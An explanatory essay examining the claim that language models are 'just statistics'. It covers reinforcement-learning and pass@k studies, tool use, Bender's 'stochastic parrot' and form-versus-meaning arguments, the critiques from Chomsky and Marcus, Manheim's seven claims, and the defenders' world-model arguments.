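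Researchers set that limit by sampling. Lin distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from any single sample of it, and a user who sees one wrong answer has seen one sample. The measure pass@*k* gives the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try will probably fail on the first, but it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries.

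The best-known evidence for the critics comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version did. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The team read the base model's working for 25 very hard school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

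*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a smaller model. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 29 problems that it had previously got wrong when always choosing the most probable token. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 samples per problem. "Reweighting" is a fair description of the change in these experiments, and it also explains why the gains were useful, since most people ask a question only once.

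*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason for the limit. In a common method, the model answers each problem several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, every reward equals the average of zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Across five models, standard training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. When the researchers first trained the models on a few worked solutions from a stronger model, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models. That gain depended on new text to imitate, so it does not show that reward alone would have been enough.

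Longer training gives a stronger test. For *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial task in which they could check every step. Their model learned to replace strings of letters according to fixed rules. For instance, if *ae* can become *c* and *bc* can become *a*, then *bae* can become *bc* and then *a*. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model only for giving the right final letter in the right format. The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the 256-token limit.

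Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 tries at each. Afterwards it solved such problems reliably within 16 tries. It had learned to merge steps, for example by replacing *bae* directly with *a*, which is valid but was not among the steps it saw in pretraining. Merged steps began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and became more common than single steps at around 12,500, so a short run would not have shown them. Qwen3-4B, a general language model, showed a similar effect when simplifying logical circuits.

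This result counts against the claim that reward can only bring out solutions that a base model would find in a realistic number of tries. The base model still matters, because the merged steps combined rules it had learned in pretraining. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) likewise reports that reinforcement learning produced new combinations of skills only in models that already had the component skills, and otherwise amplified what was already there. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained on programming tasks solved 60–70% of some unfamiliar combinations, but almost none of the problems that required a different kind of solution.

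Shen and colleagues found both effects in chess. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could make correct moves that the model had almost never chosen more likely, but it also reinforced some wrong ones. Their larger models solved more puzzles on the first try but hardly any more within 16 tries. So whether a gain is mere reweighting depends on the problem and the length of training, and can't be inferred from the fact that the model started as a text predictor.

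### When the model can use tools

The critics' reply is harder to defend when a model uses tools, because some of the text in the context then comes from outside the model. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove that access to a tool extends what a model can realistically produce. They imagine a black box that returns a random string of *m* bits for each input and always returns the same string for the same input. A model that can query the box is certain to get the string, while a model without access has to guess, with a 2<sup>−*m*</sup> chance of success, or about one in a million for 20 bits. For a few hundred bits, no realistic number of guesses would be enough.

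A model could in principle work through most useful calculations in words, because they are not random, but Lin and Xu argue that this often takes too much text. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, but writing out each check would exceed any context the model could use.

They also trained Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, to use the programming language Python, and tested it on 512 hard mathematics problems. With 256 tries per problem, the trained model solved 15.4% of the problems that the original, working in text alone, did not, while the reverse was true for only 1.8% of the problems. The trained model also did better on problems that depended more on abstract insight than on computation. But the original model had neither Python nor the extra training, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

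*KARL* (2026) reports that, after reinforcement learning, an agent that searches for information did better with two tries than the model it was trained from did with 16. This is evidence that reinforcement learning did more than slightly improve first tries, although Yue and colleagues saw base models catch up at well over 16 tries.

Lin also distinguishes the training objective from the deployed system. Lin accepts that every call to the model is still next-token prediction. But in a system with tools, the whole loop of commands and results can act as a policy over actions. GeneGPT, for example, connected a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The databases supplied the answers, but the model had to write the right queries, and someone who judged the system by the pretraining objective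 would have expected a much lower score.

### Why an objective does not describe a mechanism

Even without reinforcement learning, there is reason to doubt the inference from "trained to predict" to "only predicts". In the Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that the inference confuses levels of explanation and would fail even for a model trained only to predict.

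Alexander's main example is evolution, which shaped human brains through survival and reproduction. People solve mathematics problems with brains that evolved because they helped their ancestors reproduce, but a person doesn't have to think about reproduction at any step of the calculation. Next-token training similarly adjusts a network to improve its predictions, and the network can keep any procedure that helps. For example, it might learn to add because adding helps it predict the word after "three plus three is".

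Alexander describes several levels. At the outermost, evolution designed the brain's ways of learning, and companies designed the training of AI systems. Below that is learning by prediction, then the knowledge and procedures it produces, and finally the neurons or numbers that carry them out. He concedes that the comparison with reproduction is slightly off, because it matches evolution with next-token training, which belongs one level lower.

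Alexander finds a closer match in predictive processing, also called predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory signals, compares its predictions with what arrives, and adjusts itself to reduce the error. On this theory, a child learns partly by predicting what a teacher will say next, much as a network learns by predicting the next token. He concludes that people are predictors of sense data at the same level that language models are next-token predictors, and that at the level where people do more than predict, models do too.

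The argument about levels is sound and doesn't depend on any theory of the brain, but it shows only that we can't infer how a model works from its training objective. The same objective can produce a table of sums or an adder, so one has to look at what a particular model does. Defenders who add that good prediction requires a model of the world need a further argument.

The comparison with the brain is weaker. Predictive processing is a theory of how the brain works, and Alexander calls the likeness close but "not exact". He also puts off discussing the large difference between tokens and sense data. Tokens in pretraining mostly record what people chose to write, while sense data come from a person's surroundings and change when the person moves.

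The two also differ in when predictions are corrected. If the theory is right, a brain keeps predicting for as long as it is awake, and events keep correcting it. Someone who expects a tiger to leap left soon finds out whether it did. A language model gets a comparable correction in pretraining, but in ordinary use its parameters stay fixed and there is no withheld word to check its output against. Lin lists the lack of a body and of continuous learning among the ways current models differ from people. Language models therefore resemble predictive processing most during pretraining and least when people are using them.

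## What critics mean by "just statistics"

A critic can accept that next-token prediction describes only a model's training and still hold that the trained model lacks something essential. Critics disagree about what is missing. The linguist Emily Bender says it is meaning, Noam Chomsky says it is the kind of grammar that people have, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says it is the ability to work with symbols. Many others who say "just statistics" mean only that a chatbot is a large autocomplete.

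### The 2021 definition

The best-known form of the criticism is the phrase "stochastic parrot". Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell introduced it in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* (2021). They were reacting to the rapid growth of models such as GPT-3.

Much of the paper is about the environmental effects of large models and the data used to train them. Training these models uses a lot of energy, and the paper argues that the environmental damage falls hardest on marginalised communities, who are also the least likely to benefit. Text from the internet overrepresents dominant viewpoints, and the more of it developers collect, the harder it is to know what is in it. The paper recommends weighing the environmental impact and financial cost before building a model, and documenting datasets carefully.

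The paper uses the parrot comparison in discussing a further risk, that fluent machine-written text can mislead people. It defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training text, using probabilities to combine them but "without any reference to meaning". Linguistic forms are words as written or spoken, apart from what they mean.

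This definition combines three claims. A language model does use probabilities, so that part is true in the probability sense. The part about stitching together observed sequences suggests the counting sense, in which a model reuses pieces of its training text. The claim that the model does this without any reference to meaning doesn't follow from the other two. A traveller with a phrasebook stitches together phrases that someone else wrote and still knows what they mean.

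Manheim (2026), in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, objects that the stitching description fits Markov chains, such as n-gram models, but not transformers. He grants that this objection may be unfair to a paper meant to warn of practical dangers rather than make a philosophical argument.

Bender's account of statistical methods covers more than stitching text together. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) describes them as algorithms that extract patterns from training data and use those patterns to give outputs for new inputs. This is the estimation sense, and it allows a model to handle sentences that nobody has written before. She also separates three things that researchers call generalisation: working on data that developers held back from training, suiting many tasks with one type of algorithm, and learning as flexibly as a person does. She considers the third far more problematic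 than the others. So evidence that a model goes beyond its training text does not by itself contradict her.

### Form without meaning

The argument about meaning is older than the parrot. Bender made it with Alexander Koller in 2020, in reply to widespread claims that language models understood language, and Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, a set of lecture slides, gives it in outline:

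1. A language is a system of signs, each of which pairs a form with a meaning.
2. Developers train language models to predict strings of text, so a model's only input is form.
3. A learner with access only to form can learn only patterns in form, however intelligent it is. (Bender and Koller imagined such a learner as an octopus.)

Bender calls it misleading to compare language models to children learning language from what they hear, because children learn in rich social situations, where the words are about things going on around them.

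She adds in her slides that even a competent reader does not get a speaker's whole meaning from the words alone. In an example from her work with Alex Lascarides, one person wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. The other says yes. When the first takes this as advice to bring the umbrella, the other replies, "I didn't say that." A listener who knows English knows the conventional meaning of "yes". As an answer to the question, the word also commits the speaker to the claim that it is raining. The advice about the umbrella is a further inference, which the speaker can disown. To work out the commitment and the inference, a listener has to consider what the speaker knows and wants.

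Readers do the same with writers who are far away or long dead. According to Bender, they also do it with a chatbot's output, although it has no speaker whose intentions they could work out. In the El Español interview *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she says people imagine a mind behind the text because human writers draw on context and knowledge when they write.

The strongest version of this argument applies even to a model that always writes what a well-informed person would have written, because the reader would still be supplying the intent. The argument depends on its third step, that patterns in form reveal nothing about meaning. That step is a claim about what a text contains, and calling the learner statistical neither supports nor weakens it.

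Bender has also made the point in ways that are easier to refute. In a 2024 lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers questions at random. Taken literally, this is wrong. Unlike the toy's answers, a model's answers depend on the question, which is why it can name the capital of Australia more often than someone picking cities at random.

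The statement is more plausible as a claim about what models are trained to do, because pretraining favours likely text whether or not it is true. But developers now also train models with rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems, so the correct answers these models give after such training are a result the training was meant to produce.

A 2023 talk announcement from UCLA Library describes language models in similarly strong terms, as "nothing more than ungrounded text synthesis machines" that only model the distribution of word forms. "Ungrounded" means that nothing connects the words to the things they are about. The announcement is right about the pretraining objective, but the claim that models are "nothing more" needs separate support, because the objective does not establish how a model works.

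### Which systems, and what warning

Bender applies the phrase to language models, not to everything sold as AI. She argues that "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies. The term covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess or Go, transcribe speech, recommend products and match photographs of faces, which she describes as separate systems built for particular purposes. In her slides, she complains that text generators are harder to criticise because they share the name "AI" with protein models, which biologists find useful and researchers built from careful datasets.

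Success at predicting protein shapes therefore doesn't answer the parrot criticism, nor is the criticism a reason to distrust protein models. The distinction is less clear for translation, which used to need its own software but is now also done by chatbots. A chatbot that searches the web or runs programs is also a harder case, because the language model is only one part of it.

Critics also use the phrase to warn about how people talk about language models. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) argue that words like "reasoning" and "hallucinating" hide the limits of what they call "probabilistic automation systems". They think such words encourage misplaced trust and distract from the responsibility of the people who build and use the systems. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), they recommend describing what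 people build or use a system to do, and avoiding metaphors of thought. In the El Español interview, Bender suggests that people could say they enter text into ChatGPT, rather than talk to it. She also blames the companies' design decisions, including the first-person pronoun and the dots that appear while the system processes a request, as if someone were typing.

*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2026) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that researchers' use of anthropomorphic terms was widespread and growing. This supports the complaint about habitual use of such terms, but whether a given term is inaccurate depends on what the system does.

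Bender and Inie quote a 1976 warning from the computer scientist Drew McDermott about programmers who name the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could convince anybody that it carried out some part of understanding. His advice left open that they might succeed. Bender and Inie go further and hold that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent. No test score could refute that position, though a critic can ask for a reason to accept it.

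The warning also applies to how people describe each other. Four days after ChatGPT's release in 2022, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Language Hat's *linguist vs chatbots* reproduces part of a magazine profile in which Bender objects that people do not merely produce words by probability. Her slides give the question "how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" as an example of dehumanisation, which means failing to regard another person as fully human. She uses the phrase to distinguish models from people, and Altman's joke removes that distinction. Her objection is partly moral, so evidence about what models can do would not answer it.

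Five years later, Gebru has different concerns. In a November 2026 interview with the journalist Gil Duran, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she said that "magical machine gods don't exist" and described talk of superintelligence as a way for billionaires to argue that they should be the ones in control. When journalists ask how she knows there is no such machine, she tells them that she is the wrong person to ask.

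Mitchell is more willing to credit models with abilities. Manheim reports that Mitchell and colleagues, in a 2025 paper, oppose autonomous agents on safety grounds and assume that models can do far more than parrot. He contrasts this with Bender's 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, which calls models "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete". So the 2021 paper is not a reliable source for what any one of its authors now thinks of current models.

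### Chomsky on grammar and explanation

Chomsky's objection to statistical models predates neural language models by decades and has little to do with meaning. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), he compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. He thought it fair to assume that neither sentence, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English, so a model based on past occurrences would rule out both on the same grounds. Yet English speakers recognise only the first as grammatical. Chomsky concluded that grammaticality cannot be the same as likelihood.

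A small calculation shows how well this works against simple counting. Take a bigram model with add-one smoothing, and suppose that none of the word pairs in either sentence occurred in its data. The model gives each pair a probability of 1/(*c* + *V*), where *c* is the number of times the pair's first word occurred and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. "Green", "ideas" and "sleep" each come first in a pair in both orders, so their factors cancel. Once the opening word of each sentence is given, the grammatical order is more probable than the reversed one by a factor of

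(*c*<sub>furiously</sub> + *V*)/(*c*<sub>colorless</sub> + *V*).

If the vocabulary has 30,000 words, and "furiously" occurs 40 times and "colorless" 10 times, the factor is 30,040/30,010, or about 1.001. The model gives the grammatical sentence only a slightly higher probability, for a reason unrelated to grammar. Norvig's test on old books showed that other models do much better, so the argument is strong against this way of counting but weaker against probability in general.

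Chomsky chose a nonsensical sentence to show that grammar does not depend on meaning either. A model that had mastered English grammar would therefore answer his 1957 objection, but Bender could still say that it had learned only form.

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a March 2023 essay in the *New York Times*, Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull described ChatGPT as a statistical engine that matches patterns in enormous amounts of data, whereas a human mind works with little data and looks for explanations. In their example, someone can describe an apple falling, or predict that it will drop when a hand opens. An explanation adds that any such object would fall because of gravity, which also covers cases that have not occurred. They argued that language models can only describe and predict.

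The essay also claimed that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well. Children acquire only certain kinds of language. No known language negates a sentence by always placing a special word third, for instance, and linguists in Chomsky's tradition think a child could not acquire such a rule in the normal way. If the essay is right about models, their success with English does little to explain why human languages have the form they do. The biologist Johan Bolhuis and colleagues have likewise argued that language models are not models of human language.

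This is a serious objection to using a language model as a theory of how people acquire language, and it would hold even if the model's English were perfect. It is a much weaker objection to claims about what models can do, since a system could learn impossible languages and still be very good at possible ones.

The essay also predicted that a model might take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John will not talk to people, when the sentence means that talking to him is no use. Current chatbots explain the sentence correctly. The failed prediction counts against the essay's view that models rely on shallow analogies between sentences, but not against its point about what children can learn.

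### Marcus on symbols

Manheim quotes Marcus as saying that "stochastic parrot" is "unkind to parrots but vividly captures something real". But Marcus's reasons differ from Bender's. He accepts that networks form rich internal representations, so he does not claim that they only repeat frequencies. He argues that the representations are the wrong kind because they lack variables and rules that apply to any value of a variable.

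Gary Marcus illustrates the criticism with an example in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). A simple network is trained to copy binary numbers, so the correct output for 1010 is 1010, and for 0100 it is 0100. Every number in the training set ends in 0. When the network is then tested on 1111, it outputs 1110. People who have seen the same examples usually answer 1111, because they have inferred a rule with a variable in it: for any *x*, the output is *x*.

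This happens because each output digit in this kind of network has its own connections, which training adjusts separately. The connections for the last digit were trained only to produce 0, and nothing the network learned about copying the other three digits carries over to them. The network therefore fits its training data perfectly without having learned the rule.

The example used a small network with a much simpler architecture than a transformer's, so it illustrates what Marcus means by a missing variable but doesn't show that a language model lacks one. Unlike this network, a transformer applies the same parameters at every position, and whether it learns general rules is an empirical question.

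Marcus expects the lack of symbols to make models' reasoning break down on problems unlike those in the training data. According to Manheim, Marcus once gave current approaches about a 90% chance of failing to lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Marcus also disclaims purely philosophical commitments, so evidence can count against his view in a way it cannot against Bender and Inie's. Manheim thinks progress in the models has already made some of Marcus's arguments obsolete without settling the matter.

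### The autocomplete picture

Most people who call chatbots "just statistics" have in mind a popular account that Gladd summarizes, then rejects, in *Why educators should care that LLMs aren't stochastic parrots*. On this account, a model compresses the patterns in a mass of text, then picks each word at random, with probabilities based on frequencies in the training data. Writing that sounds intelligent is thus the output of a sophisticated autocomplete that draws on a giant frequency table.

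Rolling dice is a fair description of sampling, but a transformer has no frequency table. "Autocomplete" accurately names the task, whether a phone completes sentences with a table of word pairs or with a transformer.

Journalists sometimes merge this picture with Bender's. The introduction to the El Español interview explains "stochastic parrot" as a system that has learned to repeat whatever is most likely in each conversation, without understanding it. "Repeat" suggests that models produce no new sentences, but under the 2021 definition models combine sequences, which allows for new ones.

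People also misread the word "stochastic" as "arbitrary". The blog post *In defense of stochastic parrots* explains the difference with poker. Any one starting hand in Texas hold 'em is random, but over many deals the hands follow a definite distribution, with a pair of aces turning up about once in 221 deals. A language model's output is random in this sense, and it can still be right nearly every time.

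One writer's impression is that wide use has made the phrase less informative. *On the Dangers of Overused AI Metaphors*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, describes how its writer first found the phrase an apt name for a specific feature of GPT-3, that it produced text without intentions. After two years of seeing the phrase everywhere, the writer thought it mainly signalled which side a person was on.

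Bender and Inie mention findings that people associate "artificial intelligence" with more competent machines than "sophisticated statistical models" or "decision support systems", and they take this as a reason to avoid the first term. But two of these labels can be true of the same system, so choosing to call it "statistical" lowers people's expectations without telling them anything about what it can do.

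### Seven claims under one phrase

David Manheim wrote his post out of frustration with this vagueness. In *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*, Singal quotes him complaining that people often repeat "stochastic parrot" without specifying the argument. Manheim borrows the term "conflationary alliance" from the researcher Andrew Critch to describe a group whose members seem to agree because they use the same words for different things. One person who calls models stochastic parrots may think they are too simple to matter, while another may want companies to be held accountable for what they do. The two would give different advice and change their minds for different reasons.

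Manheim divides the criticism into seven claims.

| Manheim's name | Claim | What could count against it | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | a model only follows token transitions derived from its training data | internal states that go beyond such transitions | dead |
| optimization-artifact | its competence is a surface pattern that collapses on unfamiliar problems | reliable success on unfamiliar problems | ill or dead |
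| unreasoning | the process inside it is not reasoning, even when the answers are right | evidence of the required process, if the critic names one | ill or dead |
| frozen | it cannot revise beliefs, because its parameters are fixed after training | learning from the context, or continued training | dead |
| teleological | it has no goals of its own | goals that persist across situations, if the critic would count them | ill |
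| social normative | it cannot answer for what it says, so it takes no part in giving reasons | a change in its social role, not a test of ability | caged and unkillable |
| spiritual | it lacks a non-computational ingredient, such as a soul | nothing that it could do | unkillable |

Evidence can settle whether the Markovian and optimization-artifact claims are true. It can also settle the unreasoning, frozen and teleological claims, but only if the critic says in advance what would count as reasoning, revising a belief or having a goal. Manheim notes that a critic who rejects every proposed test ends up making something like the spiritual claim, which he says serious critics don't hold.

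He opposes the phrase, and some of his verdicts are too confident. For example, he writes that language models are not Markovian, but a model with a limited context is formally a Markov chain, because its probabilities depend only on the tokens in that context. GPT-3's chain would have about 10<sup>9,628</sup> states, counting only full contexts, but the model does not store a frequency for each one.

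The claim that language models are frozen is also still literally true of most deployed systems, because their parameters don't change in use. The dispute is over whether this matters. Manheim's main reply is in-context learning, in which a model uses information or examples from its prompt without any change to its parameters, as GPT-3 could already do. Critics respond that this only simulates a change of belief. Manheim counters with external storage, tools and newer methods that let a model keep learning, which he thinks make fixed parameters a temporary engineering limit.

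The social claim is that language models do not reason because they are not held accountable for what they say. Some philosophers hold that reasoning partly consists of taking responsibility for what one says and giving reasons when asked. A doctor who gives bad advice can lose a licence, but the consequences of a chatbot's bad advice fall on the company that runs it or the person who followed it. Manheim considers this the most philosophically sophisticated version of the criticism, and accepts it for anyone who thinks accountability is part of reasoning. He adds that it concerns a model's status, not its abilities, and that society could change that status.

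Manheim's list also has no separate entry for the argument that a system trained on form cannot learn meaning, which he mentions only in a footnote. He thinks the 2021 paper combined the unreasoning, optimization-artifact and social normative claims, but the paper's definition ends with the words "without any reference to meaning". Bender could still object that a model's words are not about anything, even if the model reasoned well, pursued goals and revised its beliefs.

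## What defenders of language models mean

Defenders of language models all object to "just statistics", but they disagree about whether the wrong word is "just" or "statistics". Some accept that models are statistical but deny that this limits what they can learn. Others doubt that "statistics" fairly describes what accurate prediction requires. A few think that frequency organises language, which would make a statistical model the right kind of model for it. Many add that people are statistical too.

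### The String Statistics Strawman

The linguists Futrell and Mahowald accept the word "statistical" and reject what critics infer from it. They trace much of the scepticism about language models in linguistics to one argument, which they call the String Statistics Strawman:

1. Language is a formal system that generates grammatical sentences from structural representations.
2. Language models, like Markov models, are statistical models trained on surface string statistics.
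3. Linguists have known since Chomsky's work in 1957 that surface string statistics are not enough to characterise such a system.
4. Therefore language models do not model language in this sense.

Futrell and Mahowald accept the description of language and agree that simple Markov models failed. But they argue that the conclusion does not follow, because what a model learns from does not determine what it can represent after learning. People learn language from sounds, but nobody concludes that they can represent only patterns of sound.

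Futrell and Mahowald give an example of mistaken reasoning from Bolhuis and colleagues, who call language models "useless for linguistics" because the models are probabilistic, need vast amounts of data and analyse strings of words, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures, with phrases inside phrases. Futrell and Mahowald reply that the conclusion could be false even if all of this were true, because a probabilistic model can also be hierarchical.

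A small probabilistic grammar shows how. Each rule builds one kind of phrase and has a probability.

| To build | Use | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a sentence | singular noun phrase + "sleeps" | 0.5 |
| | plural noun phrase + "sleep" | 0.5 |
| a singular noun phrase | "the dog" | 0.8 |
| | "the dog that" + clause | 0.2 |
| a plural noun phrase | "the dogs" | 0.8 |
| | "the dogs that" + clause | 0.2 |
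| a clause | singular noun phrase + "sees" | 0.5 |
| | plural noun phrase + "see" | 0.5 |

The sentence "the dog that the dogs see sleeps" uses four of these rules, so its probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04. If the last word is "sleep", the probability is zero, because no rule joins a singular noun phrase to "sleep". A noun phrase can contain a clause, which contains another noun phrase, so the nesting has no limit.

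The grammar also gives a probability for every possible next word, so it is itself a language model. After "the dog that the dogs see", it gives "sleeps" a probability of 1. A bigram model trained on an unlimited supply of the same sentences uses only the word "see", so it gives "sleeps" and "sleep" 0.4 each, and "sees" and "see" 0.1 each. A six-word model would get this sentence right, but adding enough clauses makes any fixed-length model fail, as repeating "ever" did in Chomsky's example.

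Fitting either model's probabilities to text makes it statistical in the estimation sense, but only the bigram model is limited to surface statistics. Futrell and Mahowald add that even Minimalist Grammars, which formalise Chomsky's later theory, can have probabilities, and that researchers have built systems that recover hidden hierarchical structure from strings alone.

The example refutes the inference but does not show that a transformer contains a grammar. Futrell and Mahowald treat that as an experimental question, and they think the experiments favour hierarchical structure. They concede that models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and do not always generalise as people do.

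Defenders also answer the charge that language models learn impossible languages as easily as possible ones. In a 2024 experiment by Kallini and colleagues, every impossible variant was harder for the models to learn than English. People can sometimes learn such languages. In a 2003 study, volunteers learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian.

They also think it is a mistake to treat the limits of current models as limits that no model could overcome. They cite a 1980s neural network that learned English past tenses. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince criticized it at length for its odd way of encoding sounds, in units called Wickelphones. The criticism was correct, but it applied to one design choice, which later networks abandoned.

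### Whether good prediction requires a model of the world

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, was less comfortable with the word "statistics." In a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said of next-token prediction, "It's not statistics. Like it is statistics but what is statistics?" He meant that a model can compress the statistics of text well only if it captures whatever in the world produced them, including people's thoughts and feelings. He thought such a model might even surpass the people it learned from, because a user could ask it what someone of extraordinary insight would do, whether or not such a person exists.

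The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave a shorter version on television, in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023). He said, "You have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately." To support this, he gave GPT-4 a riddle. The rooms in a house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years. GPT-4 correctly answered that only the blue rooms need repainting, but one correct answer cannot show that accurate prediction requires intelligence.

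Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction, spell out the argument in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question and the professor thinks silently before answering. To predict the answer, they argue, a model has to predict the professor's thoughts, which depend on how the professor understands the question, what the professor knows and how the professor applies that knowledge. They conclude that if a model can predict a new answer the first time it appears, it must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

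Mathematics supports part of this for the best possible predictor. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) considers text from a source with hidden states, each of which makes some tokens more likely than others. The best possible predictor needs the next-token probabilities for each state and the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the text so far.

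Suppose, for example, that someone secretly picks one of two coins and writes down a series of tosses. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Over many such records heads and tails are equally common, so their overall frequency gives the next toss a 0.5 chance of heads. But after two heads in a row the odds are 81 to 1 that the person is tossing the first coin, and the best estimate is

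(81/82) × 0.9 + (1/82) × 0.1 ≈ 0.89.

The record doesn't state which coin was used, but the best predictor has to take the coin into account. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, distinguish two tasks. A model first has to learn how the source works, in this case that there are two coins with these biases. It then has to infer from each new text which state the source is in.

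However, the mathematics requires less of the predictor than the word "world" suggests. The only information it needs about the coin is the bias. A program that recorded only the number of heads minus the number of tails could make the same predictions, and people may disagree about whether it contains a model of the coin.

*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) gives an even smaller counterexample to a strict version of the claim, showing that perfect prediction doesn't require a full representation of the source at every step. Suppose the only possible texts are ACA and BCB, each with a probability of one half. The second letter is always C, so a perfect predictor can represent A and B identically after reading the first letter. It can still use the first letter later, when it predicts the last one.

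Real models are not perfect predictors, and a model can gain most of its accuracy from shortcuts. In the grammar of dogs, a program could match the main verb to the nearest noun. This works for the 80% of sentences without a clause and, by luck, for half of the rest, so the program gets the verb right 90% of the time without representing any nesting. The blog post *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a medical example, in which a weak model can guess that a patient with a cough also has a fever because the two words often occur together. The post argues that greater accuracy eventually requires a model of the disease. Training continues to reward any reduction in error, but it does not guarantee that the network will find the general rule.

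In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. Its predictions for new sequences were nearly perfect (an *R*<sup>2</sup> above 0.9999, where 1 means no error). If the transformer had learned Newton's law of gravitation, a little further training should have let it predict the forces between planets and their suns.

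Instead, the forces the model predicted fitted a different, absurd formula in each of five sets of solar systems. One formula made force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), where *m*<sub>1</sub> is one of the two masses, and left out distance. In the board game Othello, models that the researchers trained to reconstruct the board often got it wrong, but the boards they produced still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Predicting a legal move requires only knowing which moves are legal.

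The orbit result depends on the design of the network. The original researchers had cut each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so the network began with no information about which positions were close together. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, gave a transformer continuous coordinates and added noise to its training data. With a long context, it fitted an ellipse to the earlier positions and continued the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. When they limited the context to the last few positions, it represented Newton's forces instead. Since both methods predict orbits well, accurate prediction alone does not determine which one a model learns.

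Critics can also infer too much from failures. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. The best model chose legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map implied by its routes looked nothing like Manhattan, and the model did much worse when it had to take detours. They concluded that the model's map was incoherent.

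Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of that model and found an accurate map. From its internal activity, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they changed the model's encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, the model usually based its next move on the new position. This worked on at least one ride for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. The illegal turns came mainly from errors in tracking where the taxi was. The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and on long, unfamiliar rides the signal for the right one became too weak. Strange routes alone therefore do not show that a model lacks an accurate map.

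### Language as a matter of frequency

Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, treats frequency as central, whereas most defenders play it down. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak (1924–2016), who defined language as everything that people say and write, rather than a system of signs or a faculty of the mind. On this view, frequency of use is the main principle that organises language. A pattern is a rule if it is frequent and an exception if it is rare, so an error becomes a rule when enough people make it.

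Mańczak's evidence came largely from the history of Latin. The verb *ambulare*, "to walk", was used constantly and wore down irregularly to *aller* in French and *andare* in Italian. In the rarer sense of a horse's amble, it kept a more regular form, *ambler* in French. Latin also expressed 18 as "two from twenty", but its descendants replaced this with forms modelled on simpler sums, such as the Italian *diciotto*, "ten and eight".

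Mańczak also held that a theory of language must be tested by using it to produce language, much as chemists confirmed the composition of water by making it from hydrogen and oxygen. Borchmann thinks language models have passed this test and generative grammar has not. He regards the models' success as a large-scale confirmation of Mańczak's thesis.

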